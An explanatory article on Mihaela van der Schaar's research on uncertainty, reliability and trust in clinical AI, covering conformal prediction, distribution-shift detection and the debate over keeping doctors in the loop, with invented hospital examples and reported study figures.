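# Mihaela van der Schaar on uncertainty, reliability and trust in clinical AI

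## What van der Schaar wants AI to do in medicine

Mihaela van der Schaar is a professor of machine learning, artificial intelligence (AI) and medicine at the University of Cambridge. She completed a doctorate on video compression at Eindhoven in 2001, worked on video streaming at Philips and joined the University of California, Los Angeles in 2005. She moved to Cambridge in 2018 and co-directs the Cambridge Centre for AI in Medicine there. Her group, the van der Schaar Lab, develops machine-learning programs that learn from past patient records to predict a new patient's risk, course of disease or response to treatment. She has also given evidence on AI to British politicians, for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) and for *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026), a report by the cross-party parliamentary group APPG AI.

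Van der Schaar gives AI a supporting role in medicine. On a 2022 slide in *How machine learning can drive the transformation of healthcare delivery*, she wrote that machine learning "can't do medicine" but can provide trustworthy information that people can interpret and act on. It gives risk scores, treatment recommendations and new hypotheses to an "augmented" clinician, researcher or patient, who decides what to do with them. Uncertainty estimation was tenth on her list of twelve technical problems that the field had to work on.

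In a 2020 keynote at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, van der Schaar argued that machine learning had done wonders on problems where people can verify the solution (VentureBeat, 2020). Anyone can see whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and a game of Go has a winner. In medicine, it is often unclear what counts as a solution, and solutions are hard to check. For example, two cancer patients who look alike on paper can fare quite differently. She said that before clinicians act on a model's output, they need transparency, an understanding of risk, and the avoidance of implicit bias. The need to understand risk follows fairly directly from the difficulty of checking, because a doctor who cannot verify a prediction when it arrives needs some other indication of how far to rely on it.

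Since then, van der Schaar has continued to hold that humans should make the decisions. In a 2023 Guardian article, *AI-powered personalised medicine could revolutionise healthcare*, she called the replacement of humans in medicine by intelligent computers "a fantasy". In 2025 she wrote the van der Schaar Lab's *AI Agents* with Tennison Liu and Marika Niihori. It describes systems that take actions towards a goal instead of only returning a prediction, and the aim is still to extend human capability "without replacing human judgment".

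The machine's share of the work has grown a good deal, though. The three authors imagine a network in which one AI agent simulates a patient's outcomes, another plans, and another turns the findings into hypotheses, while an AI "copilot" oversees the rest so that human experts stay in control. A clinician using this network would see much less of how a recommendation was reached than one reading a single risk score, and would depend more on the system's own warnings.

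### Reality-centric AI

Van der Schaar sets out her programme most fully in *The case for Reality-centric AI*, a van der Schaar Lab essay she wrote with Andrew Rashbass, a former chief executive of The Economist Group. The essay is undated but probably from late 2022 or early 2023. The 2025 post on agents places it about three years earlier, before the rise of large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT). Van der Schaar used the term "reality-centric AI" before MPs on 8 March 2023, and Bedorf (2023), in *The governance of artificial intelligence*, linked to the essay that September.

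Van der Schaar and Rashbass define Reality-centric AI as AI that can work "effectively, reliably, and accountably in the real world". They contrast it with what they call Petri-dish AI, which takes on problems that are clean and simple to state, even if hard to solve, such as playing games or making discoveries in biology and chemistry. They don't think either approach is wrong in itself, but they argue that it matters where a designer starts. A designer who simplifies a messy setting through explicit assumptions can later put some of the mess back, while one who starts from a clean setting has to add complications that the model was never built to handle, which seems much harder.

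They also claim that today's models "cannot operate within, or are fatally brittle in, the real world". They give reasons but no measurements. Data are scarce, faulty and expensive. Regulations, technology and human goals change after training. When a model is widely used, people who act on its predictions start to behave differently, which changes the environment the model operates in.

The claim is too strong as a statement about every model, and van der Schaar's own later writing has a counterexample. In *AI can transform health and medicine* (2025), Floto, van der Schaar and McKinney describe OSAIRIS, a tool for preparing radiotherapy scans that saves doctors at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge hours of work. An NHS radiologist who knew what the task required developed it with Microsoft Research. The three professors warn in the same piece that tools which work brilliantly in the lab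 can fail in the NHS and end up in a "boneyard of algorithms". Van der Schaar needs only this weaker claim that good results in the laboratory do not establish that a tool will work well on a ward.

The research agenda has eight "pillars", and three of them concern reliability and trust.

The fourth pillar is about change after a model goes into use. Van der Schaar and Rashbass write that retraining can fail because there is too little new data, it costs too much, nobody knows when to start, or the model has become too important to take offline. They therefore want models that adapt in use. Where a model does not adapt, they want its users to at least see how certain its predictions are.

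Pillar six is human control. In medicine and finance, regulation may require rigorous testing and human sign-off, and the essay's idea of accountability includes uncertainty estimates and "guarantees on performance". These demands are in tension with pillar four, since a model that keeps adjusting itself is no longer exactly the one that people tested and approved. Van der Schaar and Rashbass acknowledge both pillars but don't settle how far each should yield to the other. They also don't specify whether a guarantee would cover, for example, the average error rate or the error rate for each group of patients.

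Pillar seven requires designers to work out when and how a model communicates with people. Researchers, doctors and others need different things from it and judge its performance differently. For example, a doctor on a ward round may have no use for an uncertainty estimate that a statistician finds informative.

*Forging Human-Machine Partnerships*, a piece on the van der Schaar Lab's website signed by Andreas Bedorf, not van der Schaar, goes further and calls for machines to become "fully trusted co-workers" of clinicians. The pillars describe a more conditional trust, which should fall when the model is applied to unfamiliar cases.

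### One prediction and how it can fail

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days each new patient will stay, so it can plan its beds. (The numbers here are invented.) The hospital has records of 40,000 past admissions, with each patient's age, diagnosis, blood results and length of stay. A model derives its rules from these records, which are called its training data. For a 78-year-old woman with a broken hip, the model predicts a stay of nine days.

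The prediction of nine days could be wrong because the outcome varies in ways the records don't capture. Of two women with identical records, one may leave on day six because her daughter can look after her at home, and the other on day sixteen because she had to wait for a place in a care home. This uncertainty, inherent in the data, is called aleatoric. Another 40,000 records of the same sort would not remove it, but recording who lives at home might.

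The prediction could also be wrong because the model has not learned enough. If only four of the 40,000 patients had a particular rare blood disorder, almost any pattern could fit those four, and a slightly different sample would have produced a quite different prediction for a fifth. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more records of such patients would reduce it.

The distinction matters because the bed manager should plan for a range of dates for the woman with the broken hip, but should probably ring a haematologist about the patient with the blood disorder.

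Uncertainty quantification means attaching to each prediction a measure of how far it may be wrong. The screen might show "five to sixteen days" instead of "nine days". Conformal prediction, one family of methods, sets these ranges so that, on average, they contain the true value at a chosen rate.

Now suppose the hospital starts sending hip patients home early with visiting nurses. Typical stays drop to five days, but the model still predicts nine. This is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. It can also happen when a model is used in a new place or population. Floto and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool built on data from mostly white Western populations. It may work less well for South Asian patients, who have a higher risk of type 2 diabetes, heart disease and stroke.

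Shift is a particular problem for uncertainty estimates because they usually rest on old data too. The range of five to sixteen days was right for the old discharge policy, but after the change it may be wrong and still look just as trustworthy. Detecting this requires separate monitoring methods that compare incoming patients with earlier ones. Even when nothing general has changed, a single patient can be an out-of-distribution case, such as a child assessed by a system that learned only from adults.

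Deferral means passing a case to a clinician when the model should not decide it. The hospital might accept the model's estimate for most patients but ask a doctor for one for the child and the patient with the rare blood disorder. In selective prediction, the model answers only where its output is judged trustworthy.

Because van der Schaar leaves the decision to the clinician, she wants the model to supply the information the clinician needs to judge, case by case, when to rely on it. Suppose a doctor knows only that the model is right nine times in ten. If she accepts every prediction, she adds nothing, and if she works out every case herself, the model saves her no time. She can also overrule the model when it looks wrong to her, but the result then depends on how good her hunches about the model are, because its average accuracy does not identify which predictions are wrong.

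### The case for leaving the doctor out

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an opinion piece published in the medical journal JAMA on 17 August, rejects this division of labour. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: eliciting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skills.

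Their next claim is the one that threatens van der Schaar's position. They write that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also beats the two together, so a human who stays in the loop to correct errors will probably make care worse. According to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), Emanuel's explanation is that doctors will make more mistakes when they overrule the AI's recommendations. The claim covers cognitive work, not physical procedures, and epocrates quotes the authors as saying their conclusion is "unsettling but seems probable".

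John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies they cite were only simulations and that some contradict their conclusion, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), which drew on a report in Wired. The criticism is fair, but it may not hold for long, because better trials could support the same conclusion. The EMARKETER article *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. This shows what doctors would accept, but it is little evidence of which arrangement is better for patients.

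The results on human-AI teams are mixed. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that AI alone can outperform humans who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but adds that such tasks do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice. By contrast, doctors with a chatbot matched the chatbot alone in a Stanford-led study of difficult management questions, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

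Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make a different argument, which does not depend on doctors being more accurate than AI. In an October 2026 commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. They argue that choosing a treatment is different because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that choice has no single correct answer. They say someone must be responsible for the decision, and that this responsibility is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision".

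The two papers disagree about how to judge a treatment decision. Emanuel and his co-authors count prescribing in line with guidelines as success. Parsons and Rodman reply, in effect, that real patients often fall outside the populations behind the guidelines, or want something other than what the trials measured, so departing from the "technically correct answer is often good medicine". If they are right, a system could score very well on guideline tests and still choose badly for some patients. But insisting on the clinician's own reasoning could lead to avoidable deaths if such cases are rarer than they think.

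Van der Schaar can use the accountability argument, but her case for uncertainty estimates rests on performance, and there she needs an answer to the JAMA piece. Some simple arithmetic shows what the answer would have to be. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that an AI system gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right and clinicians alone get 800. Suppose the system flags 100 cases as doubtful, and that left to itself it would get 50 of those right, along with 850 of the other 900. If clinicians take over the flagged cases and get 70 right, the team scores 920. It beats the AI alone even though the clinicians are worse on average. If they get only 40 right, the team scores 890 and Emanuel and his co-authors win. In general, with a share *d* of cases deferred,

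team accuracy = (1 − *d*) × AI accuracy on the cases it keeps + *d* × clinician accuracy on the deferred cases.

If clinicians leave the other cases alone, the team does better than the AI alone exactly when the clinicians are more accurate than the AI on the deferred cases, regardless of which is more accurate overall. If they also reverse 40 right decisions among the 900 unflagged cases and correct 10 wrong ones, the team's total falls from 920 correct decisions back to 890.

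So her position works only if the flags pick out the model's errors, clinicians do better than the model on the flagged cases, and clinicians change their behaviour in response to the flags. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting an AI. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those whose AI gave flawed suggestions in three of the cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who got accurate suggestions throughout. Because everyone took the course, the trial cannot show how much it helped, but it clearly did not make the physicians immune to flawed suggestions. This bears on the proposal by Floto and colleagues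 to train clinicians to appraise algorithms much as they appraise clinical evidence.

Bihorac also describes a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed systematically biased AI predictions to 457 American clinicians. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, and highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore it. The highlighting explained the predictions but did not warn that they were unreliable, so the study does not refute van der Schaar's proposal. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that clinicians will make good use of whatever signal they are shown.

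As models improve, clinicians may outperform them in only a few cases. If even those cases disappear, performance would no longer be a reason to defer to a doctor, and accountability would be the only argument left for keeping the decision with a human. Uncertainty estimates would still be needed, because an AI system treating patients on its own would still meet unfamiliar cases and need some way to tell when to order another test or hold off on a treatment.

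## Putting a reliable range on each prediction

The van der Schaar Lab writes in *Data-Centric AI* that it wants models to "know what they don't know". Conformal prediction estimates a model's uncertainty using only a record of how far off it has been on patients it did not learn from, so the model doesn't have to assess its own weaknesses. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their team developed the idea in the 1990s, and Bellotti and Zhao (2025) describe it as a mainstream method today in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*.

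### From past errors to a range

The split version of conformal prediction is popular because it requires training the model only once. Take the hospital that wants to predict length of stay from 40,000 past admissions. Suppose it will accept a miss rate, written α, of 0.1, so it wants ranges that contain the true length of stay for 90% of patients. (The errors here are again invented.)

1. The hospital sets aside *n* = 99 admissions at random as its calibration set and trains the model on the rest.
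2. It runs the trained model on those 99 patients and records each error, meaning the number of days between the predicted and the actual stay, ignoring the sign.
3. It sorts the errors and picks the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 100 × 0.9 = 90, so it picks the 90th smallest. Say that this is six days.
4. For each new patient, it adds six days to the prediction and subtracts six days from it. The prediction of nine days for the woman with the broken hip becomes a range of three to fifteen days.

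Suppose the new patient's error, which nobody knows yet, is ranked by size with the other 99. If nothing sets her apart from the calibration patients, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of theirs, which would put her true length of stay inside the range. In general, the range contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α.

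The argument holds even for a poor model, which makes large errors on the calibration patients and therefore gets wide ranges. The range doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so "six days either way" could reflect erratic discharges or a model that has learned too little. A hospital might still use a very wide range as a cue to call in a doctor. The lab also builds conformal ranges around input data to spot unusual records.

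The argument does need exchangeability, which means that every order in which the calibration patients and the new patient might have come must be equally probable. Random draws from one stable population meet this condition. But a hospital calibrates on past patients and predicts for future ones, so it has to assume that nothing relevant has changed. The switch to early discharge for hip patients is one change that would make this assumption false.

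The calibration set also has a minimum size. With eight patients, the formula gives 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth error to pick. The only range that keeps the 90% guarantee is then infinitely wide. A finite range requires *n* ≥ 1/α − 1, or at least nine patients when α = 0.1.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

Doctors often want to predict a series rather than a single number like length of stay. They may want a patient's white blood cell count on each of the next five days, for example. *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) extended the split method to such forecasts. It followed a 2020 method by Alaa and van der Schaar based on the jackknife, which estimates a model's uncertainty from the effect of leaving out parts of its training data. The jackknife needs no separate calibration set, but it guarantees only 80%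 coverage when it aims for 90%, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of model parameters.

One patient's daily values are not exchangeable, because Tuesday's count depends on Monday's. The 2021 method therefore treats each patient's whole series as one case, so only the patients have to be exchangeable.

The other difficulty is that a doctor reading a five-day forecast wants all five ranges to hold. If each range has a 10% chance of missing, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 50%. The method therefore divides α by the number of steps, *H*. With *H* = 5 and α = 0.1, each day's range may miss only 2% of the time. The chance of at least one miss is then at most the sum of the five chances, or 10%, however the misses are related.

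This requires more calibration data. The width for each day is now the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − 0.02)⌉-th smallest error for that day. With 49 patients, the rank is 50 × 0.98 = 49, which is the largest error. With 48 patients, it is 49 × 0.98 = 48.02, which rounds up to 49, but there are only 48 errors. So a five-day forecast needs at least 49 calibration patients, compared with nine for a single prediction.

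Stankevičiūtė and colleagues compared their method with three others, all built on recurrent neural networks (models that read a sequence step by step). The three were the 2020 jackknife, a network trained to output upper and lower limits directly, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and uses the spread of the answers. On artificial series with ten noise settings, the conformal ranges contained the whole five-step path in 90.6% to 94.6% of cases. The jackknife's ranges contained it in 97% to 100% of cases but were wider in nine of the ten settings. The figure was at most 67.2% for the direct-limits network and 5.6% for dropout.

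They left the jackknife out of the tests on real data because it took too long to compute. The table gives the share of test series whose whole path stayed inside the ranges, which was meant to be 90%, with the average width of a range in brackets.

| Data | Steps ahead | Conformal | Direct limits | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database | 2 | 94.0% (20.6) | 89.3% (16.2) | 40.2% (3.6) |
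| EEG recordings of brain activity | 10 | 96.5% (61.9) | 48.0% (21.4) | 3.3% (7.4) |
| Daily COVID-19 cases in UK districts | 50 | 89.7% (734) | 15.0% (137) | 0.0% (61) |

The conformal method has by far the most dependable coverage, though much of its lead comes from dividing α by *H*. Without that step, its coverage was 89.0% on the blood counts, about the same as the direct-limits network's, and 59.4% on the EEG data. Its higher coverage also comes with wider ranges. On the COVID-19 data, they were more than five times as wide as those of the direct-limits network, and a range can be so wide that a doctor learns nothing from it.

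The COVID-19 result also has less theoretical support than it seems to. With 50 steps, α/*H* is 0.002, so the formula needs at least 499 calibration series, but the experiment had only 100. Even using the largest of 100 errors at every step would guarantee only about 50% coverage of the whole path. The measured coverage was much higher, at 89.7%, probably because a model that misses a district on one day tends to miss it on neighbouring days too, so the misses are concentrated in a few districts. The districts' series also cover the same dates, so the calibration errors came from the same weeks the model was forecasting. A health service making a live forecast would have had to calibrate on an earlier period, when the epidemic may have behaved differently.

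*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) criticises the method for ignoring temporal information when it builds the range for each step. The width of the day-three range depends only on past day-three errors, even though errors on neighbouring days are often related. Using that relation might give narrower ranges with the same coverage.

### Average coverage and the individual patient

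In both methods so far, every patient gets a range of the same width for a given step. The guarantee permits this because it is about the average patient. Suppose the hospital's ranges contain the true length of stay for 94% of its routine patients, who make up nine-tenths of the total, and for only 54% of the rest, who have complicated illnesses. Then

0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%,

and the guarantee holds. But for the complicated patients, who are the ones a doctor most needs to be warned about, the range is little better than a coin toss.

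Earlier work proved that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every possible kind of case from a finite sample, as Seedat, Jeffares and colleagues note in *Improving Adaptive Conformal Prediction Using Self-Supervised Learning* (2023). A hospital can instead calibrate separately for a few groups. Lu and colleagues maintained coverage across demographic groups this way when classifying skin images, according to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026). However, each group then needs its own calibration patients. A finite 90% range requires at least nine, so the hospital with four records of a rare blood disorder could not calculate one for those patients alone.

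The 2023 paper, which van der Schaar co-wrote, instead adjusts the width of the range to the difficulty of the case. It builds on an existing technique in which a second model predicts how large the first model's error will be. The hospital divides each calibration error by its predicted size, picks the 90th smallest ratio, and multiplies it by each new patient's predicted error. If the ratio is 1.8, a hip patient with a predicted error of two days gets a range of plus or minus 3.6 days, and a heart-failure patient with a predicted error of six days gets plus or minus 10.8 days. The guarantee on average coverage still holds.

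Errors are hard to predict, though, so Seedat and colleagues give the second model an extra input. They hide some of a patient's data, such as a blood result, have an auxiliary model fill it in, and use that model's error as the input. The hospital knows the hidden value, so it can measure this error immediately, even for a new patient whose length of stay is still unknown. A large error suggests an unusual case, for which the main prediction may be off too. This is called "self-supervised" learning because the right answers are already in the data and nobody has to label them.

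On an artificial dataset, the older technique gave ranges that were too narrow for the hard cases and too wide for the easy ones, so its coverage was right only on average, as with the hospital's 94% and 54%. The extra clue largely corrected this. Seedat and colleagues then tested the method on six public datasets, including Concrete, Bike and Facebook, none of them clinical. The ranges became 3% to 10% narrower on average in every dataset, and coverage held up overall.

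Most of the narrowing came from cases in sparse parts of the data, where the ranges had been very wide. This is an improvement only if the narrower ranges still contain the true values for those cases, which can't be determined from average coverage. On three of the six datasets, the average distance by which true values fell outside their ranges grew slightly.

Conformalized quantile regression, a rival method that Romano and colleagues published in 2019, also produced narrower ranges. It trains the main model to output upper and lower limits and then calibrates them. In the paper's appendix, its ranges average 0.90 in width across the six datasets, against 1.59 for the self-supervised method, and adding the self-supervised clue only reduces this to 0.87. The lab's method has the advantage of working with a model that nobody can retrain, such as a commercial product. Seedat and colleagues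 suggest that it could also put ranges around a doctor's judgements.

### When a hospital calibrates only once

The 90% guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that a hospital might have drawn. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) think that medical researchers have overlooked this. A hospital would get 90% in the long run if it drew 99 new patients before every prediction, but real hospitals calibrate once, or rarely, and keep using the same set. If those 99 patients happened to be unusually easy to predict, the ranges are too narrow for everyone who comes afterwards.

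They tested this on images of colon tissue, which a model had to classify into nine tissue types. For classification, conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels instead of a range, for example "normal colon mucosa or cancer-associated stroma". The target coverage was again 90%. With calibration sets of ten images, average coverage was above 90%, consistent with the theory, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only when the calibration sets reached 200 images.

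The mathematics predicts nearly the same figures. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) states the standard result: if calibration and future cases are independent draws from one population and no two errors are equal, the coverage obtained from one calibration set follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution, where *k* is the rank of the error that sets the width. For the hospital this is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. For a 90% target, the formula gives:

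| Calibration cases | Rank of the error used | Chance that true coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 20% |
| 50 | 46th | 11% |
| 99 | 90th | 6% |
| 200 | 181st | 1.5% |

So the critique is right, but how much it matters depends on the hospital. One with 40,000 admissions can easily spare 1,000 for calibration, which reduces the standard deviation of coverage to about one percentage point. The problem is serious for rare diseases, small clinics and new tests, where labelled cases are scarce. It also makes it harder to calibrate by group. If the hospital splits its 1,000 calibration patients into 20 groups of 50, on average about two of the groups will have coverage below 85%.

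All these figures depend on the patients not having changed. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that coverage need not follow the beta distribution under distribution shift or when cases depend on one another.

A hospital can guard against an unlucky calibration set by basing the width of its ranges on a larger error. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a change of this general kind, so that the guarantee remains informative when data are few. In the length-of-stay example, using the 90th smallest error leaves a 46% chance that true coverage is below 90%. Using the 95th smallest cuts this to about 2.5% but widens the range for every patient. This doesn't help much with only ten calibration patients, because even using the largest error leaves a 35% chance of falling short. Kladny and colleagues similarly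 consider guarantees that hold for a single calibration set useful only when the set is very large.

The lab's methods all predate this critique and do little to address it. The forecasting method makes the problem more pressing because it needs more calibration cases for each extra step. The self-supervised method makes the ranges fit individual patients better, but it doesn't reduce the luck involved in drawing the calibration set, and in the 2023 experiments it used another portion of labelled data to train the model that predicts errors. It can use unlabelled records for the auxiliary task, which reduced the average width of the ranges from 3.89 to 3.60 when only a tenth of the records had labels, but gave no benefit when 30% or 40% had them. The old jackknife may be the most relevant of the three because it needs no calibration set and its heavy computation matters least on small datasets,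 though its guarantee is weaker.

### Use in healthcare research

Conformal prediction is still uncommon in medical AI. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) surveys research mostly from 2020 onwards. Of the roughly 85 healthcare studies in its summary table, three use conformal prediction, all on medical images, and ten use Monte Carlo dropout. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* also finds limited use of conformal prediction in clinical risk models based on tables of patient data, the kind a hospital would use to predict length of stay.

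Lechuga López and colleagues add that clinics make little use of uncertainty methods of any kind, partly because many are too slow for real-time decisions and researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate them. Speed is less of an obstacle for split conformal prediction, which needs only one pass over the calibration set and then an addition and a subtraction for each patient. But the lab's evidence for its interval methods also comes from stored data. The lab tested the 2021 paper's ranges on past intensive-care records and other existing datasets, and used no patient data in the 2023 paper. In neither paper did it test whether clinicians make better decisions when they see a range.

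## Detecting that the patients or the data have changed

A prediction model usually gives no sign that its patients have changed. *DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022), a checklist for people who build machine-learning systems, warns that models can "fail silently", giving wrong predictions with too much confidence. In one of its examples, from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained models to recognise the disease on chest scans, and many did not realise that their comparison scans came from children. The models had learned to tell adults from children, which made them seem to detect COVID-19 reliably.

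The obvious check is to compare predictions with outcomes. A hospital can do this within weeks for a model that predicts length of stay, but would have to wait ten years for one that predicts ten-year survival. Much of the monitoring therefore has to start with the incoming records, before anyone knows the outcomes.

Checking incoming records can detect only some kinds of change, though. In covariate shift, the mix of patients or the quality of the data changes, but a given record still implies the same outcome. For example, an eye-screening system trained on sharp images may receive blurrier ones in use. In concept drift, the records look the same but imply a different outcome. For example, the switch to early discharge shortened hip patients' stays without changing their records, so no check on those records could detect it.

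### Checking each record

*Data-SUITE* (Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) compares each new record with the training data, without using the prediction model. The method first adds artificial records that resemble the training records, to give it more to learn from. It then compresses each record into a few summary numbers and uses them to predict every feature of the record, such as age or weight, with a 95% conformal range around each prediction. By default, a record counts as inconsistent if more than half of its features fall outside their ranges. If the ranges are wide, the record counts as uncertain, even when its values fall inside them.

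*DAGnosis* (Huynh, Berrevoets and colleagues, 2024) predicts each feature of a record from its Markov boundary, the smallest set of other features that makes the rest of the record irrelevant to the prediction. It finds these sets using a graph whose arrows link features that depend directly on each other. An expert can supply the graph, or an algorithm can learn it from the training data. *DAGnosis* flags a record if any feature falls outside its predicted range.

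Suppose a nurse admits the woman with the broken hip and types her weight as 85 kg instead of 58 kg. Her height and her body mass index (BMI), which a clinic worked out the week before, are correct. The two methods might then produce these ranges (all figures invented):

| Feature | Recorded value | Data-SUITE range | DAGnosis range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 78 | 60–91 | 52–96 |
| Height (cm) | 160 | 153–174 | 186–199 |
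| Weight (kg) | 85 | 62–88 | 54–62 |
| BMI | 22.7 | 24–32 | 31–35 |
| Haemoglobin (g/L) | 118 | 102–146 | 98–150 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 138 | 132–145 | 131–146 |

A weight of 85 kg is ordinary, so a check for impossible values would miss the error. Data-SUITE could miss it too, because the wrong weight goes into the summary numbers and pulls the predicted weight towards it. Only the BMI then falls outside its range. That is one feature in six, well short of half, so the record passes. DAGnosis predicts a weight of about 58 kg from height and BMI alone, so it flags the recorded weight. It also flags the height and the BMI, because each of the three values disagrees with the other two. It can't identify which one is wrong, but the nurse can see which three to check.

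For Data-SUITE's main medical test, Seedat and colleagues trained a model on American prostate cancer records to predict mortality and applied it to British ones. They ranked the British patients by the width of their ranges, then compared the model's accuracy on those with the narrowest and widest ranges. Averaged over groups of different sizes, accuracy was 11 percentage points higher for patients with the narrowest ranges. The difference was 8 points with the next best method, a Bayesian neural network, which is close given margins of error of about 2 points. Data-SUITE had a clearer lead on a dataset of electricity prices.

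On real datasets, the records flagged by standard out-of-distribution detectors overlapped with those flagged by Data-SUITE by only 1% to 18%. Most of the records that Data-SUITE flagged therefore seem to be like the one with the mistyped weight, with ordinary values in an unfamiliar combination.

Huynh and colleagues tested DAGnosis mainly on artificial data with 20 features. They changed how two of the features were generated in half of the 20,000 test records and measured how well DAGnosis and Data-SUITE found the altered records. The F1 score combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of altered records found, and a perfect score is 1. When relationships between features were non-linear and few features were linked, DAGnosis scored 0.93 and Data-SUITE 0.75. With four times as many links, the scores were 0.84 and 0.76. DAGnosis also located the problem better. When only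 the last of four linked features was altered, it flagged an average of 1.05 features per inconsistent record, compared with 3.48 for Data-SUITE.

The graph doesn't have to be perfect. In a test with 100 features, Huynh and colleagues introduced between 10 and 40 errors into a graph of 50 links. DAGnosis still scored 0.63 to 0.73, against 0.49 for Data-SUITE.

DAGnosis's flags would be correct less often on a ward, where far fewer than half of the records are faulty. In its best setting, DAGnosis found 95% of the altered records and 91% of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged about 9% of the sound records. Suppose 10 of 1,000 admissions have a faulty record. DAGnosis would find nine or ten of them and raise about 93 false alarms, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. The hospital could reduce false alarms by widening the ranges, but it would then miss more errors.

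A flag also doesn't necessarily mean that the record is wrong. Huynh and colleagues used a dataset on incomes to train a model on men and high-earning women, then added low-earning women to the test data. DAGnosis flagged one woman's country of birth, Peru, because every woman in the training data with her job came from the United States. Her record may well have been correct, but the training data contained nobody like her. In a hospital, staff should correct a mistyped weight, but they should rely less on the model when a patient's record is correct and the training data contained no similar patients. Patients from groups that are rare in the training data would probably trigger such flags more often.

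### Finding out why accuracy has fallen

Once a hospital knows enough outcomes, it can see that its model has become less accurate, but it may not know why. In DC-Check, Seedat and colleagues argue that a warning has little practical use if it lists tens or hundreds of features that have changed. In *Going Beyond Static*, Liu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each change contributes to the loss of accuracy.

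The method works with time series, such as a patient's hourly blood pressure. Two patients can have the same average blood pressure while one is stable and the other is deteriorating, so the method describes each series by properties such as its average, trend, short-term variability and number of abrupt changes. It also includes fixed facts about the patient, such as age.

To score one property, the method compares old and new patients who are alike in all the others. Let *p*(*x*) be the model's error rate for old patients whose other properties have the values *x*, and *q*(*x*) its error rate for new patients with the same values. The property's score is the average of

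*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)

over all patients. If the model errs on 10% of old patients and 18% of otherwise similar new ones, the blood-pressure trend gets a score of 8 percentage points. But the score also includes any difference that no recorded property explains, such as a change in living habits. The scores therefore don't add up to the total loss and can't be read as shares of the blame.

Exact matches are rare, so the method estimates the comparison with models that predict the error rates and a model that predicts whether a patient belongs to the old or the new group. The estimate is reliable in large samples if either the error models or the group model is right. The method needs some similar patients in both groups. Liu and colleagues leave out patients whose data make their group almost certain, so the most unfamiliar patients may be excluded from the comparison.

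They tested the method on stored intensive-care records of 23,100 patients from MIMIC. In one test, they trained a model to predict death on patients averaging 57 years old and applied it to patients averaging 77. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 73.8%. The researchers had created this shift by selecting patients on age, and the method correctly gave age the highest score. Reweighting the training data to balance the ages then recovered some of the lost accuracy.

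A test on predicting ventilator use gives stronger support. The model was trained on patients' first 24 hours in intensive care, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 81.3% on new patients' second 24 hours. The ten highest-scoring properties all concerned patterns over time, which suggested that the change of period mattered more than the change of patients. Liu and colleagues checked this by testing the model on the new patients' first 24 hours, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

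The scores can still be hard to interpret. When a model trained on the last 24 hours of data was used to predict death from the first 24, the highest-scoring property was the trend in Braden activity, a rating of how much a patient moves about. Liu and colleagues note that many changes in this rating may go unrecorded early in a stay. The model's problem may therefore have come partly from when nurses recorded the rating.

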